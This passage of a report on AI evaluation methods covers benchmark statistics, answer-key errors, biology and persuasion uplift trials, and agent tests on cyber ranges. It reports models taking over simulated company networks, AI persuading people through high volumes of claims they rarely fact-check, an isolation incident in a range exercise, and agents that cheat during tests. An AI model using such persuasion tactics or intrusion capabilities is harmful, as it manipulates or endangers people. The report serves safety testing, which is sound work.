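| the score is above 65% | Trial | About 7% | About 6% |
| the upper bound is above 65% | Trial | Under 1% | About 70% |

The lower-bound rule puts the risk of error on the public, because a model that should go through the trial would avoid it about two times in three. The upper-bound rule puts the risk on the developer, who may have to pay for a trial that the model didn't need. Using the score itself divides the risk almost evenly, but treats 66% on 50 questions the same as 66% on 5,000.

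The upper bound seems the better choice for a danger screen. With a false alarm, the developer loses a few weeks and the price of a trial, while a miss could let a dangerous model through. The developer can reduce false alarms by adding questions. With about 900 questions, the margin of error falls to roughly 3 points, and the developer of the 60% model would have to run the trial only about 13% of the time. A score of 70% would then exceed the mark under all three rules. When a high score is reassuring, as in a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, the cautious rule uses the lower bound instead.

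These figures assume the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the writers took 20 laboratory scenarios and produced ten versions of each. If the model gets either all ten versions of a scenario right or all ten wrong, the test effectively has 20 questions and a margin of error of about 20 points. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, has 1,290 tasks drawn from 430 vulnerabilities, each divided into three phases. A tester who treated the 1,290 results as independent would probably be too confident in the score.

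### These questions, or all questions like them?

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two ways to interpret a model's score. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the specific questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, of which the test questions are treated as a sample.

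If a model always gets the same 140 questions right and the same 60 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, with no uncertainty, because every run gives the same result. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by the 3.2 points calculated above, because it might have scored higher or lower on another 200 questions, and repeating the same test would not reduce that uncertainty.

If a model has a 70% chance of getting each question right, one run gives a standard error of about 3.2 points for both kinds of accuracy, and ten runs reduce it to about 1 point. In general, part of a score's variance comes from differences between questions, and the rest comes from inconsistent answers to the same question. More runs reduce only the second part, while more questions reduce both.

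A safety standard nearly always needs generalized accuracy (accuracy on similar questions in general) rather than benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the test's own questions), because attackers will not restrict themselves to the questions on the test. Testers often report one percentage without specifying which kind of accuracy they mean. The usual formula, which divides the spread of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report* points out that two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without the evidence showing that one is better at such questions in general.

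The statistical tool that NIST recommends trying is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which researchers in other fields have long used. In a simple version, it assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question,

where p is the chance of a correct answer. If a model's ability is 1, it has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. The tester fits this equation to the answers of many AI models at once, treating the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. "Mixed" refers to this combination of fixed abilities and random difficulties. Averaging a model's chance of success over the whole curve then gives its generalized accuracy.

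Keller and colleagues tested the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite tests knowledge in several languages. On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave accuracy estimates close to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. Repeating each question without a GLMM also improved on the simple average, though by less.

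The method also estimated how hard each question was. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly difficult for the models, and a question's estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the difficulty label its writer had given it. Models may struggle with different things from people, or the labels may be wrong. Either would be a reason not to choose hard questions for the screening test by asking experts what they find hard.

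Models can have the same average score on two tasks even though their results vary in different ways. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. Their results varied more from one question to another on the penguin task, and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the fallacies task. A tester with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on extra questions for the penguin task and on extra attempts at each question for the fallacies task.

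The extra precision depends on more assumptions. If difficulty doesn't follow a bell curve, or if questions that are hard for one model are easy for another, a simple GLMM may give a narrow interval that misses the true value. Testers can check some of these assumptions against the data. For a legal threshold, the simple average has the advantage that a judge can understand it and a developer's lawyers have less to dispute.

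GLMMs are also useful when testers ask the same questions under several conditions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used them on two safety benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench, running each prompt several times both with and without web search. Giving each prompt its own random effect prevented the repeats from counting as new questions. The researchers also corrected their main results for the number of comparisons, because at the usual 5% level about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance.

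Inconsistent answers are a problem in themselves once people rely on a model. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. The finding draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models, in which the researchers usually gave an AI agent each task five times. Two agents that each score 70% can be very different to work with. If one always fails the same tasks, its users can learn to avoid them, but if the other's failures change from run to run, its users can't plan around them.

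The researchers asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal and repeated runs as a basic requirement, but the draft discusses repeats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers described their findings as preliminary and based on few benchmarks. Their case is also stronger for ordinary use than for misuse, because an unreliable model can still be dangerous if someone is willing to try 20 times.

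### Errors in the answer key

Confidence intervals do not account for mistakes in the benchmark itself, which can be substantial. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real software problems. A model writes a fix for each problem, and hidden tests check whether it works. People had already checked the problems, hence "Verified" in the name. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The error rate in the remaining problems is probably lower, since faulty tests are one reason models fail.

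OpenAI also found that some of the problems had appeared in frontier models' training data. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that reproduces the original fix from training can pass a faulty test that rejects a different but equally good fix. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

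Epoch also had to repair its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier launched with 50 problems in July 2025 and has 43 in the new version. Since specialists made this many errors in a prominent benchmark, a regulator should not assume that a new set of questions about dangerous biology has fewer.

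Errors in a danger screen's answer key can make a model look safer than it is. If the key is wrong for 10% of the 200 questions, a model that would really get 70% right would score about 63%. That is below the mark, so the model usually would not be sent to the trial unless the rule uses the upper bound. Adding 700 questions of the same quality would narrow the interval but leave it centred on about 63%.

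Errors also distort other measures. The Princeton University researchers found mistakes in the marking of τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. An agent that was confident in a correct answer looked overconfident when the key marked that answer wrong. After the researchers removed the known errors, almost every agent's measured ability to predict its own failures improved. A standard that relies on a benchmark could therefore require an independent check of a random sample of the answer key, including some questions that every model gets right.

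### Contamination, secret questions and saturation

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The score then partly measures memory. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, and people post and discuss benchmark questions online. Even training on the benchmark's format can raise a score.

The main defence is to keep the questions secret. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme tests models on withheld data. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), one group of participants supplies unpublished data and a task, and another supplies models. NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

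The programme is small and does not yet test for dangerous capabilities. It started with results from a single model on three tests, which NIST (2026) described as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST cautions against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks, although it hopes that some generalisation will be possible once the programme has many more tasks.

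DualChem is more relevant to safety standards. Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI developers, created this chemistry benchmark with CAISSI, the US government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts put together its 600 questions and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. The questions are about work that could be used for good or harm, such as synthesising a protein, and Scale keeps them private. Earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise.

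Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly. The best reached about 67%, with a margin of error of just under 4 percentage points if the 600 questions are independent. Scale's researchers were more surprised by how the models handled risk. The models often disagreed with experts about how sensitive a question was, and they answered most of the questions they themselves had identified as possibly dual-use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These are the company's own figures, and outsiders can't easily check them because the questions are secret.

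*CyberDualEval* reached a similar conclusion about hacking. It scores each response by how much the response reduces the effort still needed for an attack, and found that current models don't distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. Because two teams found the same weakness in different fields, it is less likely to be a quirk of one set of questions.

Keeping questions secret makes wrong answers harder to catch, as the errors in FrontierMath suggest, because fewer people can check them. One solution would be for testers to let vetted outsiders inspect the questions and to publish a small sample, which they then retire from the test. Testers also need an agreement about logs if the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer could otherwise read the questions after the first test.

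Even a secret benchmark eventually becomes saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the corrected version by September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

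Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in the biology benchmarks they studied were no longer informative. They used item response theory, a method closely related to the GLMM that also estimates the difficulty of each task. Some tasks still distinguished between models, and recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter most for real-world risk. An overall average can hide this progress. If every model answers the easy 80% of a benchmark correctly, a model that improves from 20% to 60% on the hard questions raises its total only from 84% to 92%. A standard should therefore track scores on the hard questions separately and specify in advance what will replace the benchmark when it saturates.

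### Does the claim match the test?

Even a flawless score can mislead if people conclude too much from it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, proposes three questions to ask about any announced result: what exactly is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match?

Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score only about 65%. They considered three claims that people might base on a high score:

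- The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA mostly supports this, because experts wrote the questions and they resemble other graduate-level tests.
- The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence, including questions on medicine and engineering and some without answer options.
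- The model can reason at graduate level in general. GPQA largely fails to support this. A developer would have to show, among other things, that the model also does well on other reasoning tests and on problems outside science.

Salaudeen and colleagues consider five kinds of validity to judge whether a claim and a test match. Two are construct and external validity, and the other three concern whether the test covers all the relevant cases, whether its results agree with an established measure, and what happens when people act on the scores. They call their ratings of GPQA subjective, and another panel might rate it differently. No benchmark is likely to satisfy all five completely, so a regulator who required that could not use any. The check is more useful for narrowing a claim than for deciding whether a test is good or bad.

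The check also works on safety claims. A researcher at Scale told FedScoop that DualChem was partly meant to study how much a novice gains from a model, but the team tested whether models answer written chemistry questions correctly. A high DualChem score is a good reason to run a volunteer trial like the one in the biological clause, but it can't replace such a trial.

Salaudeen and colleagues worry mostly about developers who exaggerate what their models can do. In safety testing, developers are often tempted to understate it instead. A developer may want to claim that its model can't help with a weapon, but a low score on a narrow benchmark is weak evidence for that. Salaudeen and colleagues propose a remedy that would help in both cases. They say that before a model is used in a critical field, the developer should state which claims its tests are meant to support and why the tests are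 valid evidence for them.

### NIST's guidance after the comments

In July, the International Network still called the January version of NIST AI 800-2 an initial public draft. When NIST asked for comments, it said it did not plan to publish them. The Princeton researchers and the civil rights groups released their own, but nobody outside the agency can easily see what AI developers asked for. That makes it harder to judge whether a later version has become weaker, and for whose benefit.

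In August, NIST released a separate draft on evaluation, NIST AI 200-2, and invited comments until 6 October (NIST, 2026). The draft describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This could suit the civil rights groups, who had asked for benchmarks designed for housing and other specific fields. It is less suited to a shared threshold, because developers who each build their own test can't compare their scores. A regulator who wants a shared threshold for frontier models would still have to choose one benchmark, check its answer key and decide which end of the score's interval to compare with the threshold.

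## Experiments that measure how much a model helps people

A benchmark score describes only the model. Whether the model makes someone more capable also depends on what they could already do, and on whether they can get good answers from it and act on them. A model could score 90% on questions about laboratory work and still be of little help to a biologist who already knows the answers.

The same gap exists in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network on their own, in every run they completed. UK AISI, which ran the test, did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so we don't know whether a skilled intruder would save weeks with them or do nearly as well with existing tools.

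An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people. Researchers give the model to a randomly chosen half of the participants, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than those who don't, and would have done better anyway.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public uplift trial in biology. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and its design shows what each part of such a trial is for.

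The trial's 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had minimal laboratory experience, so it can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

The comparison group is the baseline for measuring how much the model helps. In this experiment, 76 participants could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices and network. The other 77 had the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being assigned to a group, so that the groups would start out alike.

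Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The researchers judged this by comparing laboratory measurements with set pass marks.

Blinding keeps graders' hopes from influencing the results. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together, so the graders couldn't tell who had used AI. But the participants knew whether they had used it, and someone who expects a model to help may try harder, or may give up sooner when it doesn't.

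The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began and their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. With five tasks and several ways to measure each, a team that chose its analysis afterwards could probably find something that looked like an effect. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but they were still blinded, so they couldn't have chosen the change to favour one group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

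### What the novices achieved

In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. The p-value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about three times in four.

The other results slightly favored the AI group, which had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but this was one of many comparisons, so chance could explain it. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

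Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 85%, which is a reason to run another trial but well short of proof.

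Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to think it helped them less, and people who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety

The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups, because only nine people in total completed the core tasks. When planning it, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete them, and a trial with about 75 people per group would almost certainly have detected a gap that large.

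A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the model doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, n is about 320, roughly four times the size of the groups in the trial. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement and would reduce n to about 250. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 9.2%, which is 1.4 times the starting rate, would take about 1,640 people in each group, or about 1,290 with a one-sided test.

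The researchers' own calculation leads to the same conclusion. If the models had nearly doubled the share of novices who succeeded, from 6.6% to about 12.4% (an odds ratio of 2), the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it.

These results also show a flaw in the biological clause, under which a developer passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference in completion rates is below 15 percentage points. For the core tasks in this trial, the upper end is about 6 or 7 points, so the 2025 models would pass easily, even though the same data can't rule out a doubling of the completion rate. A 15-point limit is strict when half the volunteers succeed without help, but very lax when one in 15 does. A second limit, on the ratio of the two groups' completion rates, would improve the clause, but with a base rate this low the developer would then need a much larger trial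 or easier tasks.

### How the benchmarks and the trial could both be right

By 2025, frontier models were outscoring experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help novices. Participants in the trial had access to Claude Opus 4, and most made slow progress.

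The trial doesn't show that the developers were wrong. They acted because they were uncertain, and much of that uncertainty remains because the trial can't rule out a doubling.

The benchmark scores may also be accurate, because they measure something different from the experiment. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, although a picture can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. Heavier use didn't predict success in cell culture, so asking more questions probably wouldn't be enough.

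Another explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that people can't learn from text. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a policy research institute, tested this by re-examining the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). One task begins with choosing materials, which participants can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so a lack of practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. By the researchers' count, only 29 people used the right materials and a workable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

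Part of the problem was therefore bad advice. That makes the null result less reassuring, because developers can correct a model's mistakes faster than novices can acquire practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same errors and handle badly worded questions better. The 41% may be too optimistic, though, because the people who chose correctly were perhaps the most able. The researchers concede that the others might have failed in the lab anyway. Better advice is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but measuring that uplift requires another trial.

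### Persuasion, where the effects were large

Experiments on persuasion have produced much clearer results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The study was by UK AISI, the University of Oxford and others, and was first released in June.

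In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned persuader, and rated their agreement again. The conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each type of persuader moved people's ratings compared with the control group.

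| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI models | An instruction to persuade with information | About 13 to 14 |

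The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the issues and could win prizes of up to £1,000, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's persuasive advantage over the coached debaters. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims.

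Personalisation may also explain AI's persuasive power, but the evidence conflicts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one research team that found messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and an earlier study led by Hackenburg that found only small effects. A standard that restricted only personalised messages could therefore miss the feature that makes these models most persuasive.

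The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to either an AI model or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A regulator setting a threshold for manipulation would have to decide whether to base it on the immediate or the later effect. The immediate effect matters more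 when the concern is a payment to a fraudster or a vote the next day, and the later effect matters more when the concern is lasting change in public opinion.

The experiments also favoured AI in some ways. All the conversations took place in text, between strangers, and participants were willing to spend several minutes on them. Canvassers usually meet people in person, where a warm manner may count for more, and few voters would read 300-word replies from a campaign. But comparing single conversations leaves out AI's ability to hold thousands at once.

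Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI replaces a persuader rather than how much it helps one. For a campaign that already employs canvassers, this is still close to measuring uplift, because canvassers are what the campaign had before. Replacement also helps explain why these effects were so much larger than those in the laboratory. An AI model can do the whole job of persuading somebody by text, but a novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand. The persuasion researchers also had thousands of conversations and a 100-point scale, so they could detect differences that would be too small to detect in a trial where nine people succeeded.

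### Cost, ethics and delay

The laboratory trial took roughly 22,600 hours of participants' time. Raising each group to 320 people would take about 95,000 hours, and would also require staff, materials and a laboratory large enough for everyone. Most researchers use smaller samples. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, and the median study they discussed had 110 participants.

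Ethics limits how realistic proxy tasks can be, because more realistic tasks teach volunteers more dangerous skills. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to find the equipment, buy the materials without attracting attention and put the steps together. A model might help more or less with those parts than with the laboratory work.

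Secrecy makes the evidence harder to judge. Paskov and colleagues found that three of the 16 studies they discussed would probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons, and that published studies often leave out important details of their methods. If developers are more willing to publish reassuring results, the published evidence will make models look safer than they are.

The results also arrive late. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. GPT-5 came out partway through the trial and the AI group received access to it, so the result reflects a changing mix of models. Keeping the model fixed would have made the result easier to interpret, but it would have applied to a model that was going out of date.

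### Proposed remedies

The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several remedies, including freezing model versions and creating a shared library of tasks. A shared library would save each team from designing its own tasks and make trials easier to compare, but the tasks could end up in models' training data, as benchmark questions can.

They also want common rules for control groups. Blocking all AI makes the comparison clear but increasingly artificial, now that search engines include AI summaries. Comparing each new model with the previous one is more realistic, but can hide a gradual rise in risk. If five models in a row each make success 1.2 times as likely as the one before, each increase looks small, but together they make success about 2.5 times as likely. A standard could require both comparisons, which would take a third group of volunteers.

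Giving novices more training in using AI would address their difficulty in getting good answers. It would also make them less like ordinary beginners and more like determined attackers, who might practise for months. That is probably better for setting a safety threshold, because an estimate based on average beginners could understate how much a model helps the attackers who matter most.

Evidence that is easier to collect can fill some of the gaps between trials. Researchers can compare groups of users while a developer releases a product in stages, as they can when studying AI and productivity. This works for office tasks but would not work for weapons, because the purpose of testing there is to learn about the danger before release. Researchers can also return to the records of an old trial, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, and check whether newer models still give the same bad advice.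 This is much quicker than recruiting hundreds of volunteers, but it shows only whether the advice has improved.

The US government has begun drafting common guidance on uplift studies. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI published an initial draft, NIST SP 2400-801, and invited comments until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Baselines are one problem for such guidance to address, since NIST has acknowledged elsewhere that many AI evaluations lack a relevant human baseline. Another is how small an effect a trial must be able to detect before a null result is reassuring.

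## Trials of AI agents and of safeguards

In a trial of an AI agent, the model runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. It may repeat this hundreds of times, whereas a benchmark question ends when the model answers it. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, although the agent may notice it and recover. The tester has more to decide than with a list of questions, and most of these decisions affect the result.

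UK AISI tests AI agents on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of the kind security specialists call a cyber range. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

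### How the design changes the result

Testers first decide what to put in the environment. Short hacking puzzles test one skill at a time, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level ones. A range, which is a simulated network, also tests whether the agent can combine these skills over many steps. The range called "The Last Ones" was easier to attack than a real network. It had no defenders watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The agent also didn't have to get into the network first. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but did not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones. UK AISI's ranges still lacked these defences when it described them in July. The hardened network that two OpenAI models broke into in every completed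 run is a more realistic test.

The environment must also keep the agent away from real systems, but this isolation can fail. UK AISI had to publish an incident report on an exercise in which it ran seven models 122 times on two ranges.

Testers usually limit the number of tokens that a model can read and write, which limits the cost and length of the attempt. Mythos Preview had 100 million tokens per attempt, and its results were still improving near that limit. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no tested model completed the chain with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, Mythos Preview would probably have scored 0 out of 10, and a reader could have concluded that it was unable to take over the network. A score that is still rising at the token limit is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

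The size of this effect varies by task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The table shows the average gain over the highest budget that testers typically use.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
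| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, so its exact size is uncertain. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small budget can also hide progress from one model to the next. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single number. Which part of the curve is relevant depends on how much an attacker can spend. As tokens get cheaper, poorer attackers will be able to afford budgets that only rich ones could before, so a standard with a fixed token limit will need regular updates.

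The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, handles errors and may summarise earlier work when the record gets too long for the model to read. If a summary leaves out a password that the agent needs 50 steps later, the agent will fail for a reason that has little to do with its hacking ability.

A scaffold can also let the agent submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added about 9 points when the models got no feedback, and about 25 when they were told whether each answer was right. Which setup is more realistic depends on the danger. A hacker finds out immediately whether a stolen password works, but someone who follows bad laboratory advice may not find out for days that it was wrong.

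Finally, the tester has to decide how to score unfinished attempts and attempts in which the agent cheated. UK AISI counts completed steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps. Three of its ten attempts reached the end, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, averaging 16. Counting only full completions would have given every earlier model a score of zero.

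But the steps are not equally hard, and if an agent gets stuck on one, the test may not show how it would do on later ones. UK AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the office network before reaching the equipment, so the failure gave little information about its ability to attack that equipment.

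### Three out of ten, then six out of ten

In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The success rate had apparently doubled in a month.

The usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable with so few attempts, but the 95% interval can be calculated exactly. For 3 completions in 10 attempts, the lower end is the success rate at which 3 or more completions would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would. This interval runs from about 7% to 65%. For 6 out of 10, it runs from about 26% to 88%.

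Both results are compatible with any true rate between 26% and 65%. But overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the results directly. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would divide the nine completions in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The two results therefore don't establish an improvement by themselves. By the formula used above for uplift trials, testers would need about 40 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, those 80 attempts could take 8 billion tokens.

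The newer version may well be better. It also completed "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. In its earlier work on token budgets, UK AISI acknowledged that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, though they were large enough to show that bigger budgets help.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the standard's threshold. The three completions in April are enough to show that a model can complete the range at all, but even 6 successes out of 10 aren't enough to show that it succeeds more than half the time. For misuse, the first threshold is usually more sensible, because an attacker can keep trying.

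### What a clean record proves

In many safety tests, the best possible result is zero failures, such as an agent never deleting a file it should have kept or never leaking a customer's data. A long record without failures is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

If an agent fails at a rate of p, its chance of completing 300 independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^300. At a failure rate of 1%, this is about 5%. Completing 300 runs without a failure therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is 3/n.

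A 1% limit on the failure rate might be good enough for an agent that drafts emails for somebody to check. But over 10 million uses, a rate just under that limit means nearly 100,000 failures. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of passing the test, and it would fail about 10,000 times over the same number of uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs, which is impractical for long agent tasks. For rare and serious failures, a standard also has to rely on other evidence, such as limits on what the agent can access.

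The calculation also assumes that the test runs are like real use. If the testers try only polite requests from patient customers, the 1% limit applies only to requests like those, and not to an attacker who searches for one that makes the agent fail.

### Average success and reliability

An agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time will succeed five times in a row only 17% of the time, if the attempts are independent. That is a problem for a company that wants to leave the agent unsupervised. Long tasks are hard for the same reason. An agent that gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time, and can't correct mistakes, would complete the whole task only 19% of the time.

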